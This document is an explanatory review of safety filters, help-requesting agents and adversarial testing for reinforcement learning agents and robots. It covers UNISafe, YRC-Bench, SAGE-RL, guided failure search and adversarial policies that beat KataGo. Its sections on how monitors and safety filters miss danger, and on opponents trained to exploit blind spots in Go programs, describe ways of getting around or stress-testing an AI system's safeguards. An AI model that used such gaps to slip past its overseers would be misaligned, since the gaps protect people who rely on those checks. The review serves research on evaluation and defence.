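No exact model exists for scenes such as a wobbling tower of wooden blocks seen through a camera, so many recent filters use a learned world model. This network compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how that state changes after each action. The filter learns its safety values from sequences generated by the world model, without further accidents on the real robot.

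The formal guarantee is lost at this step. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a proof about the latent states does not automatically apply to the real system. The filter also cannot distinguish between situations that have the same latent state. For example, if the latent state does not record whether a cup is full, the filter cannot treat a full cup more carefully than an empty one.

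### When a world model imagines a way out

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show how a world model's errors can make a safety filter fail. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two regions, but the training data never showed the car entering one of them. The model predicted that a car driving into that region would suddenly reappear in a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions learns to treat the region as safe.

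Their filter, UNISafe, therefore treats uncertain predictions as failures. An ensemble of networks, five for the robot tasks, learns to predict the next latent state. Each network outputs a probability distribution, and the uncertainty u of a transition is

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Suppose four networks predict whether a block will fall. If each gives a probability of 50%, the average distribution is no more spread out than the individual ones, so u is 0. The networks agree that the outcome is random. If two are certain that the block will fall and two are certain that it will not, the average is again 50%, but u is about 0.69. This disagreement is epistemic uncertainty.

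The researchers then replace the safety margin with

min( ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) )

where z is the latent state, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the model predicts a failure or if u exceeds ε. Because the filter computes its safety value from this new margin, it also steers the robot away from states in which every available action would lead somewhere unfamiliar.

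In a test with a simulated car, the uncertainty term helped only when the training data covered the danger poorly. The data contained 1,000 careful drives around an obstacle and between 0 and 1,000 random ones, some of which hit it. Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, the same kind of filter without the uncertainty term. Each filter classified states as safe or unsafe, and its score was the average of its accuracy on the two groups. Without any random drives, LatentSafe scored 50%, no better than guessing, and UNISafe scored 84%. With 50 random drives the scores were 84% and 93%, and with 500 or more both were 97%.

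In the car test, the researchers used the car's true position, which a real robot would lack, to switch off the uncertainty penalty when the car drove out of the image. Leaving the image was safe but unfamiliar, so the filter would otherwise have been too cautious.

### What the conformal guarantee covers

Like a blocker's threshold, ε trades missed dangers against needless interventions. Seo and colleagues set it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives a threshold from examples held back from training. For the block task described below, they proceeded as follows:

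1. They set aside 100 runs from the same source as the training data.
2. For each run, they found the uncertainty level that 95% of its steps do not exceed.
3. They sorted the 100 levels and took the 96th smallest as the threshold.

The guarantee is that a new run from the same source has at least a 95% chance of keeping at least 95% of its steps at or below the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar data but does not ensure that the filter will detect unfamiliar danger. For example, an ensemble whose networks always gave identical outputs would satisfy the guarantee without ever detecting anything.

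The guarantee also doesn't make an alarm trustworthy. Seo and colleagues argue that a transition above the threshold can reliably count as unfamiliar because few familiar transitions score that high. But if unfamiliar transitions are even rarer, most alarms will still be false. An ROC curve can hide the same problem. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter changes what the robot does.

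With a small calibration set, the result depends partly on chance. For their hardware test, the researchers used 30 runs and aimed for 90% instead of 95%. With so few runs, there is about a 4% chance that fewer than 80% of familiar runs will meet the condition.

The calibrated threshold worked well in the simulated car task. In a version where the training data contained no failures, the filter scored 94%. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the score to 71%, and lowering it by the same amount reduced the score to 90%.

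### Pulling a block from a stack

In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The agent was DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a world model, and the filters learned from 3,000 of its runs. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
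|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe's failure rate was 21 percentage points lower than that of the agent without a filter. Success rose by 14 points and unfinished runs by 7, so the filter did not reduce failures merely by stopping the robot. The last row shows a variant that uses the variance of the networks' average predictions and does not separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness. Its failure rate was 2 points lower than UNISafe's, which could be chance, and it succeeded in fewer runs than the agent without a filter.

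Cautious methods that don't measure uncertainty worked less well. Two existing methods that lower the estimated value of actions missing from the data had failure rates of 33% and 41%. A filter trained only on successful runs, which in effect treats everything else as dangerous, had a failure rate of 28%.

In a harder version with blocks of varying size, weight and friction, the agent failed in 52% of runs without a filter, 49% with LatentSafe and 22% with UNISafe. This looks like a test in conditions not seen during training, but the paper does not say whether the training data included such blocks.

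A filter can also increase failures. When a policy trained by imitating successful runs controlled the arm in the original task, the failure rate was 44% without a filter and 51% with LatentSafe. In the harder version, the researchers saw LatentSafe detect danger too late and then choose abrupt actions that caused failures. UNISafe lowered the policy's failure rate to 15% in the original task, but left 28% of the runs unfinished.

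The team also tried to make the agent itself cautious by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from its reward. That agent failed in 63% of runs in the original task and 95% in the harder one. With UNISafe added, it failed in 26% and 36%. The task reward can outweigh a soft penalty, but the filter overrides the agent regardless of the reward.

### The Jenga test

Seo and colleagues had a real robot arm play Jenga, in which a player pulls a block out of a tower and places it on top. They trained the world model on 720 runs: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower. They then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, this time with a filter in place. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with LatentSafe, even though they had given LatentSafe a stricter threshold to make the comparison fair.

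The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the 8% does not measure how often an agent would cause a catastrophe, because all 50 recorded sequences were known to end in a collapse, and a recording cannot react as an agent would when the filter changes the robot's course. The figures also don't show how often the robot completed its task. The blocks were arranged as in training, apart from small shifts in position, and the researchers acknowledge that UNISafe cannot reliably protect a tower with an entirely different arrangement.

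### From simulated rooms to real ones

Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, had already tested a reachability filter in rooms the robot had never seen. A four-legged robot had to walk to a target using one forward-facing camera and no map. Its performance policy learned from the task reward, and its backup policy learned from the safety Bellman equation. Both learned directly from images, without a world model. The backup policy took over if the robot's predicted closest distance to an obstacle fell below a margin.

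Training had two stages:

1. In the "Sim" stage, the robot practised in 500 simulated rooms with randomly arranged furniture, where collisions did not matter. At first the backup policy chose many of the actions and the filter was off. The researchers gradually gave the performance policy control and switched the filter on, so that the performance policy learned to work with it.
2. In the "Lab" stage, the robot continued in 1,000 rooms with realistic layouts, with the filter always on. This stage is meant for a controlled test site, but here the rooms were simulated too.

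At the start of each episode, the robot draws a random numerical code that influences its route, so the performance policy is a distribution over policies. The researchers adjusted this distribution in the Lab stage and calculated a PAC-Bayes bound for new rooms from the same source. They compared their method with SQRL, whose safety network learns only from whether a collision happened, and with Majumdar and colleagues' PAC-Bayes method, which has no filter.

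| | With reachability filter | SQRL | PAC-Bayes, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed collision-free rate | 70.8% | none | 30.4% |
| Collision-free, new simulated rooms | 79.4% | 71.3% | 36.7% |
| Collision-free, real rooms | 26 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Reached target, real rooms | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

The guarantee holds with 99% confidence over the choice of training rooms. The filter more than doubled the guaranteed success rate, because the bound depends on how often the robot fails in training. (The paper's text reports the rates in new simulated rooms as the bound, but its table lists the two separately.) The guarantee still allows collisions in up to 29% of episodes, and the robot collided in about 21% of episodes in the new simulated rooms. Those rates would be unacceptable for a robot in a home with children, an example Hsu and colleagues use.

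The 30 real trials are too few to validate the bound, although the team regards them as doing so. With 26 collision-free trials, the true collision-free rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 96%, which includes values just below the bound. The advantage over SQRL could also be due to chance, but the advantage over the unfiltered method is too large for that. The trials are also not fully independent, because they were three runs in each of ten rooms. Finally, the bound assumes no shift between the Lab rooms and the real ones. The team matched the simulator to the robot and chose real rooms of similar difficulty, which makes this assumption more plausible but does not prove it.

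The bound also needs many environments. In densely furnished simulated rooms, the guaranteed collision-free rate was 41% with 100 Lab rooms, 58% with 500 and 63% with 1,000. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that university researchers could hardly train in hundreds of real rooms.

The three runs that ended in neither a collision nor success all took place in one cluttered room, where the backup policy kept turning the robot away from the centre. When the researchers halved the safety margin, the robot reached the target. A wider margin is not always safer. In one simulated room, a wider margin made the backup policy steer away from a target near an obstacle and towards a wall, where the robot could not escape. The backup policy in these experiments could slow the robot but not stop it, which probably made tight spaces harder to navigate.

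### Hardware tests since 2025

More recent tests cover other robots, but few of them combine a reinforcement learning agent, new surroundings and a count of failures. In the largest, *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a robot hand attempted 4,800 goals over 13.3 hours, each requiring it to turn an object to a requested position without dropping it. The test covered two policies (each with and without a filter), four objects and six wrist orientations, or 50 goals per combination. The filter reduced drops but slightly lowered the success rate. Some loss of success was to be expected, because the filter does not receive the goal as input and is not rewarded for reaching it. The goals came from a held-out set of grasps, but a new goal is a smaller change than a new object or a new room.

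*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) changes the surroundings more. A wheeled robot drove through randomly placed obstacles with filters trained only on synthetic warehouse data. It completed all ten layouts with either of two reachability-based filters, and seven with the best unfiltered planner. If the filter made no difference, all three failures would still occur in the unfiltered runs about one time in ten. Ten runs without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%. The robot followed a planner that calculates routes from a model of the robot's motion, not a reinforcement learning agent, so the result is evidence only about the filter. The filter's safety value sometimes fell slightly below zero, but the robot still avoided collisions because the designers had made obstacles larger in its calculations than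 in reality.

Filters for robot arms have failed in more mundane ways. In the block-stacking tasks of *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the filter usually kept the robot to the permitted stacking order, but it often moved the gripper into a position from which the robot could no longer grasp the block. The filter did not cover collisions, and the arm increasingly ran into the blocks it had already stacked. *AnySafe* (2025) makes it easier to add a danger that was overlooked, though someone still has to recognize the danger first. A user can give the filter an image of a situation to avoid while the robot is in use, and a calibrated threshold determines how similar a state must be to count as a failure.

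### When the fallback is unreliable too

A fallback policy can be as unreliable in a new environment as the agent it replaces. UNISafe's safety argument depends on the robot starting in a familiar, safe state and encountering no unknown disturbance. Seo and colleagues therefore added a third option to the switching rule. If the agent's action is unsafe and the uncertainty of the fallback action is also above the threshold, the robot halts and requests human help.

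The demonstrations used Jenga blocks of different colours. When only the target block had a new colour, the uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the filter continued to work. When the scene looked very different from the training images, the robot halted. The demonstrations did not include a count of missed or unnecessary halts. Halting is also unsafe for some machines, such as drones, which cannot freeze in place as an arm usually can.

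Another option is to adjust the filter during use. The method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the world model's predictions with what the robot observes. After large errors, it considers a wider range of possible states and uses the lowest safety value among them, which makes the filter more cautious. This can correct a model that is slightly wrong at every step, but because the filter adjusts only after a large error, it can't prevent the first one from bringing down the tower.

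## Agents that ask an expert for help

A robot that halts and calls for help only has to recognise an unfamiliar situation and hand over control while someone else can still deal with it, rather than act well in it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that an agent can become almost as safe as its expert while asking less and less often, if the expert's behaviour follows a simple enough pattern. In practice, it is hard to know when to ask. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, and no method came first in more than three of them.

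Suppose 6% of an agent's episodes in new environments would end in a catastrophe. If the agent calls for help in time in 70% of those episodes, and the expert then prevents the catastrophe in 90% of them, the rate falls to

6% × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

A perfect expert would only reduce it to 1.8%, because in the other 30% of those episodes the agent asks for help too late or not at all.

### What can trigger a request

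The simplest rule for when to ask for help uses the agent's own action probabilities. For example, the agent could ask whenever the margin between its two most likely actions is below 0.1. If it gave its three actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the margin would be 0.05 and it would ask. But a small margin may just mean that two actions are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A more serious problem is that the agent can be confident and wrong. An agent that has learned to run to the end of every CoinRun level may be just as sure of its actions when the coin is somewhere else.

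Kenton and colleagues used disagreement within an ensemble of networks in their CoinRun warning score. Such disagreement can reveal a mistake that would go unnoticed with a single confident network, but not one that all the networks share.

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from the training data. Danesh and colleagues used Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and treats inputs that land far from it as unfamiliar. The input can be the raw observation or the hidden features, which are the numbers the agent's network computes on the way to its decision. A detector that uses raw observations may trigger a request for help because of a harmless new wall colour, yet miss an icy road that looks like a dry one. Hidden features may leave out the wall colour, but also a danger that the agent never learned to represent. Conformal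 thresholds, which Seo and colleagues used for their robot arm, limit false alarms on familiar inputs but not missed dangers.

An agent can also learn when to hand control to an expert by training with one and receiving a penalty each time it asks for help. The learned policy can pick up patterns that no single score captures. But the expert must be available during training, in situations like those the agent will later face, and the policy may generalise as badly as any other.

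### A model of learning by asking

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that starts without any knowledge of what is safe. At each of T steps it observes a situation x, then either chooses an action or asks an expert, called the mentor, who shows what they would do. If μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids a catastrophe in situation x, the agent's chance of getting through all T steps is

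μ(x₁, a₁) × μ(x₂, a₂) × … × μ(x_T, a_T)

Small risks add up because the probabilities of surviving each step multiply. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The agent never observes these probabilities, so everything it learns about safety comes from the mentor.

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding a catastrophe in the same situations minus the agent's chance. An algorithm succeeds if both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero as T grows.

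The mentor must be available at every step and follow a fixed policy, but need not be perfect. The guarantee is therefore only relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that matches the mentor does too. Plaut and colleagues argue that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent.

The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to new situations. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, the model assumes that

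| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

for some constant L. Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation x′ is thus almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now.

### Why asking rarely can be fatal

These assumptions are not enough to guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that asks for help on an ever smaller share of steps, there are environments where the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100% as T grows.

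A small example shows why. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions, chosen by a coin toss, is completely safe. The other is safe at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe one time in 20,000 if L is 1. An agent that knows the safe action in one section cannot infer the safe action in the next.

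Suppose the agent has a million steps and asks 1,000 times. Its questions cover at most 1,000 sections, so it has to guess in at least 9,000 others and guesses wrong in about half. It takes about 450,000 wrong actions, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of surviving them all is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

If the range had 10,000 sections, asking once in each would make the agent perfectly safe. If it had 100,000, a wrong action would be only a tenth as dangerous, but 10,000 questions would leave at least 90% of the sections uncovered, and the agent would survive only about a third of the time. For any schedule of questions, one can choose the number of sections so that the chance of survival falls to zero as the number of steps grows.

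### When a few questions are enough

In the example, the mentor's safe action can change arbitrarily from one section to the next. The positive result rules this out by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. Policies of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than a certain distance" have a VC dimension of 1, because any policy that brakes for a distant obstacle also brakes for a nearer one. When complexity is measured by the VC dimension, the theorem also requires that the situations are not too concentrated in one small region. A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, makes that condition unnecessary.

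The algorithm combines a standard learning method with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight and uses the weights to pick a policy at random, which proposes an action.
2. On a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
3. On every step, it also looks for an earlier question to which the mentor answered with the proposed action. If none of those situations is close enough to the present one, it asks.
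4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check limits how bad each one can be. Suppose the agent proposes "go" at 0.62, where the mentor would brake. If the mentor once chose "go" at 0.60, this mistake adds at most 0.02 × L to the risk under the similarity assumption. If the closest point where the mentor has chosen "go" is 0.50 and the distance limit is 0.05, the agent asks for help instead. Plaut and colleagues show how to shrink the distance limit as T grows so that the number of mistakes multiplied by the maximum harm of each approaches zero, without the agent asking all the time.

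### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent usually has a task as well, and one wrong action can permanently prevent it from doing that task well. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. It cannot learn by trial and error because a wrong choice is permanent, but it can find out which action is right by asking the mentor once.

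Some earlier guarantees judge an agent only by how well it acts in the states it has reached. By that standard, an agent trapped in Hell, where every action is equally bad, does perfectly. The 2025 paper instead starts the mentor and the agent in the same state, lets them act separately without resets, and compares their total rewards. Under assumptions much like those of the 2024 paper, the agent's average loss per step and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero. The key step in the proof is to treat any departure from the mentor's course as a catastrophe. If the chance of ever departing is 0.1%, the agent loses at most about 0.1% of the highest possible total reward. The result also covers delayed catastrophes, because the agent asks for help before it takes an unfamiliar action, such as a jump, rather than afterward.

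How often the agent must ask depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants, the bound on the share of steps with a question is

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

With a million steps, this share is about 3% for one feature and 53% for ten. Halving the share for ten features would take about four million times as many steps. These figures illustrate how the bound grows and do not predict any particular agent's behaviour, but a camera image has thousands of features, far more than in these examples. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

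The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, and nobody knows how to build one for complex inputs. For example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk rose sharply at 3 millimetres, the measure would have to treat them as very different. The theorems also describe an agent that runs for a long time and learns from every answer, whereas the agents in most held-out tests have a fixed network and a single episode.

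### YRC-Bench: meeting the expert for the first time

Danesh and colleagues built YRC-Bench to test agents in that harder setting. YRC stands for "learning to yield and request control". At every step, a rule decides whether the agent, called the novice, or the expert acts, so the novice can regain control after yielding it. The novice doesn't encounter the expert or the test tasks during training.

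The 19 environments are three grid navigation tasks, eleven Procgen games and five tasks in which a simulated robot arm follows written instructions. The test tasks differ systematically from the training tasks, for example in maze size, difficulty or the colour of the blocks. For the grids and games, the expert is a PPO agent trained on the test tasks. For the robot arm, the expert is a hand-written program with access to the solution.

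Each step by the expert has a price:

score per step = reward − α × (expert's average reward per step)

Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps. With α = 0.5, each expert step deducts 0.05 points. A novice that always hands control to the expert then finishes with 5 points, while one that earns the same 10 points with only 20 expert steps finishes with 9. The researchers combine the results for several values of α between 0 and 1 into one score.

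Most hand-over rules need a threshold, which the researchers must choose without access to the expert or the test tasks. They do this by simulating the test on the training tasks, with the fully trained novice acting as the expert and a weaker version of it acting as the novice. The weaker version has had half as much training in the grids and games, or 10 demonstrations instead of 100 for the robot arm. For each confidence score, the researchers try eleven thresholds in this simulation and keep the best.

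This procedure requires some knowledge of how badly the novice does on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues also left out environments where they could not make the weaker novice resemble the real one closely enough, and the procedure had done poorly in many of those. The results for the remaining 19 are therefore probably better than a designer could expect on a new task.

A method tuned in this way did best in 14 of the 19 environments. In the other five, a fixed rule did best: always hand over, never hand over, or toss a coin at each step. One of the tuned methods hands over at random with a well-chosen probability, and it beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Because a random rule cannot react to danger, this suggests that the total amount of help often affected the score more than the timing of the requests.

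Confidence scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments. This is weak evidence against out-of-distribution detectors in general, because the researchers used Deep SVDD with its default settings. In their appendix, they also write that the agent hands over to the expert when the anomaly score is below the threshold, although a high score should mean an unfamiliar input. If the code follows that description, the agent asked for help in the most familiar situations.

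To find out how much better a hand-over rule could be, the team trained networks with PPO on the test tasks, with the expert present. These networks had information that no real solution would have, so they approximate an ideal rule. They scored substantially higher than the best ordinary rule in 10 of the 19 environments. Choosing the ordinary rules' thresholds on the real test tasks instead of the simulated ones made little difference, except in the games CoinRun and BossFight. The main weakness was therefore that the rules were too simple, because they relied on a single threshold on a single score.

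The ideal rules also did better in 15 environments when they used the raw observation as well as the novice's internal signals. A novice that has only learned its task apparently does not produce a good signal of its own limits.

None of these scores is a catastrophe rate. In CoinRun, for example, a rule could score well by preventing only timeouts.

### A fear signal that calls the expert during training

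An expert can also help before deployment. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, present SAGE-RL, in which the expert takes over at dangerous moments in training and the trained agent then drives alone. An ensemble of networks predicts what will happen over the next few steps and produces a "fear" signal:

F = βc + (1 − β)σ

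Here c is the predicted probability of a safety violation, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and β sets their relative weight. The expert takes over when F exceeds a threshold, which drops after the model has made large prediction errors. With β = 0.5, c = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, F is 0.4. The agent would keep driving in familiar traffic with a threshold of 0.5, but would hand over control if recent prediction errors had lowered the threshold to 0.35. The agent then learns from the expert's actions, and training also penalises it for high fear.

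Hu and colleagues treat σ as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but they calculate it by averaging the spread each network predicts for its own output. If five networks confidently predict five different outcomes, σ is low even though the networks disagree. The prediction errors may reveal the problem, but only after the surprising event.

The main test used 500 traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, 400 for training and 100 for testing. The adversarial versions changed the paths of the other vehicles to make dangerous encounters, such as a car suddenly cutting in, more likely. SAC (the soft actor-critic algorithm from the diabetes experiments) and TD3 are standard algorithms. FNI-RL also learns to predict danger but has no expert.

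| Collision rate | Training scenes, normal | Training scenes, adversarial | Test scenes, normal | Test scenes, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 18.9% | 39.2% | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| TD3 | 18.6% | 42.1% | 20.6% | 46.6% |
| FNI-RL | 9.8% | 24.7% | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE-RL | 4.8% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 13.2% |

SAGE-RL had the fewest collisions in every column, and in the adversarial test scenes it also completed the most drives, 79.6% compared with 46.8% for SAC. But its safety generalization gap was about as large as the other agents', or larger. From adversarial training scenes to adversarial test scenes, its collision rate rose by 4.1 points and SAC's by 4.6. In normal traffic, the increase was 4.0 points for SAGE-RL and 2.3 for SAC.

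The comparison also cannot show how much the expert contributed, because none of the other three methods had one. The expert was an agent trained with standard reinforcement learning, and judging how good its help was would require knowing its own collision rate.

A fairer comparison used a real wheeled robot in four obstacle layouts, with 80 runs per method. SAGE-RL reached the goal in all 80 runs and SAC in 47. HG-DAgger, which also learns from expert interventions, reached it in 70. However, the team had replicated the robot and these layouts in a simulator, so the runs mainly test transfer from simulation to reality rather than performance in new surroundings.

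In another experiment, the researchers switched the simulated car to a new route after 1,000 training episodes. Fear and takeovers rose immediately, then declined as the agent adapted, which is how a good trigger should behave. But the expert for the second route had already trained on it, and a truly new environment may have no such expert.

### What asking costs

YRC-Bench applies the same penalty to every expert step, but a human's time is more valuable at some moments than at others, and each interruption is itself disruptive. The robot in Hu and colleagues' field tests chose a new command ten times a second. If it asked for help on 1% of its steps, a human would get a request every ten seconds on average. Longer hand-overs are more practical, and SAGE-RL keeps the expert in control for a short period to prevent rapid switching. When the agent takes over again, though, it may be in an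 unfamiliar situation that it would never have reached by itself. Saunders and colleagues' human-trained blocker saved human time, but a blocker also has to generalise to unseen environments.

A request can also come too late. The theorems assume that the mentor answers before the agent acts, and simulated experts can take control immediately, but a human needs time to understand the scene. SAGE-RL's cars averaged about 8 metres per second in the adversarial tests, so a car would travel about 16 metres if the driver took two seconds to react. In another of Hu and colleagues' simulations, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck. If the agent asks for help only when it sees the pedestrian, even a good driver may be unable to stop in time, so the agent has to learn to be cautious when it sees the truck.

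Finally, experts make mistakes, and handing over helps only where the expert does better than the agent. SAGE-RL has some protection against bad advice. It multiplies the influence of each demonstration by

exp( Q(expert's action) − Q(agent's action) )

using the agent's own value estimates. If those estimates are accurate, the agent largely ignores the expert's errors. But if the agent wrongly rates a life-saving swerve 2 points below its own choice, the demonstration keeps only 14% of the weight it would have if the two actions were rated equally. Such misjudgements are most likely in unfamiliar situations, where the agent needs the expert most.

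## Deliberate search for failures, and training on what it finds

An agent can ask for help only with dangers it notices, so developers can also search for its failures before deployment and train it on what they find. In 2018, a guided search found a fall by a simulated humanoid after about 33 episodes, while random testing needed about 110,000. Removing a weakness has proved harder than finding one. Researchers trained Go programs to resist a known weakness, but newly trained opponents still beat them by exploiting variants of it. In driving simulators, training on dangerous scenarios has usually reduced collisions in other dangerous scenarios, but many collisions remained.

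### Why random testing misses rare failures

Nearly all random tests cover situations the agent handles well. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) describe an example in which a car company considers one accident to outweigh the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 million accident-free test miles to show that its car is safe enough.

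The team's own agents had the same problem on a smaller scale. One type of agent kept a simulated humanoid standing from many different starting poses, and a fall counted as a catastrophe. The median agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more episodes than the agent's entire training used. Another type of agent drove on randomly generated tracks and hit a wall about once in 1,000 episodes.

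Generating a track or a pose takes almost no time compared with running the agent on it. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network to pick out the risky ones:

1. While the agent trains, they record the starting condition of each episode, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
2. They train a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from a given starting condition.
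3. For each test, they generate 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses and run the finished agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. They repeat this until the agent fails.

The records come mostly from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fail often enough for the network to learn from. The predicted probabilities may be far too high for the finished agent, but the search uses only their ranking. For example, if sharp bends are the most dangerous part of a track for both the weaker agents and the finished one, the search will focus on them.

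| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, guided tests | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows show medians over five agents. Including the time to train the predictor, the guided search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

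### Turning a biased test into a failure rate

The share of failures in a guided search is much higher than the agent's true failure rate, because the search picks difficult cases. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test a weight:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ wₜ cₜ, where wₜ = p(xₜ) / q(xₜ)

Here n is the number of tests, and cₜ is 1 if the agent failed in test t and 0 if not. The probability of starting condition xₜ is p(xₜ) in normal use and q(xₜ) in the biased test. A failure in a situation that the tester chose 50 times as often as it occurs in normal use therefore counts as 1/50 of a failure.

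Suppose 1% of tracks have a hairpin bend, and the tester uses such tracks in half of 1,000 tests. A hairpin track then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and an ordinary track has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the agent crashes on 25 hairpin tracks and no ordinary ones, the estimated crash rate is 25 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.05%, compared with a raw rate of 2.5%. An agent with a true rate of 0.05% would most likely not crash in 1,000 random tests.

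For the estimates in the table, Uesato and colleagues sampled starting conditions in proportion to p(x) × √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted probability of failure, rather than always picking the riskiest case. If two tracks are equally common and one has 100 times the predicted risk of the other, it is tested 10 times as often. Sampling this way gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are correct. The table shows how many episodes it took to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

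Guided tests also helped the team choose among 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. Random testing could not rank 36 of them because they never failed during the evaluation. With guided tests, the team selected a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one selected with random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

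### When the search looks in the wrong place

The method breaks down if the finished agent fails in ways that the weaker agents did not. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor is then insufficient, because it directs the tests towards the weaker agents' failures.

Suppose the agent in the example also crashes on one in 1,000 ordinary tracks, for a reason the predictor has missed. Its true failure rate is then about 0.15%. But there is a 61% chance that the 500 tests on ordinary tracks include no such crash, which would leave the estimate at about 0.05%. A single crash on an ordinary track would add 0.2 percentage points. The estimate is correct on average over many series of tests, as long as every situation has some chance of being tested, but a single series will usually give a rate that is too low.

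This did not happen much in the two simulators. The researchers checked their estimates against 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes, a check that would be impossible with real cars. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. All their tests drew starting conditions from a fixed distribution, so the estimates do not cover a shift in that distribution.

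A simpler search, which replays the starting conditions that led to failures in training, often found failures much faster than random testing did. But it found none for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle those starting poses and still fell from others.

### Go programs that beat professionals and lose to weak opponents

An agent that almost never fails in normal use can still have failures that are easy to provoke. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the opponent. It won by leading KataGo into a serious blunder involving ring-shaped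 groups of stones. Other strong Go programs had the same weakness, and human experts learned to exploit it without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer added examples of the weakness to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. They alternated between training an attacker and training the program for nine rounds. They also trained a new Go program based on a transformer, to find out whether the usual type of network caused the weakness.

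| Defence | Games won by known opponents | Games won by newly trained opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the weakness | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 81% with little search, 42% with much |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

"Search" means the number of positions the program examines before each move. In the first row, retraining the old opponent took 8% of the computing power used for the defence. Training the opponent with the 81% win rate took less than 5%, but that opponent won only 4% of games when the program searched eight times as many positions. The defences therefore made the programs harder to beat but still vulnerable to new opponents.

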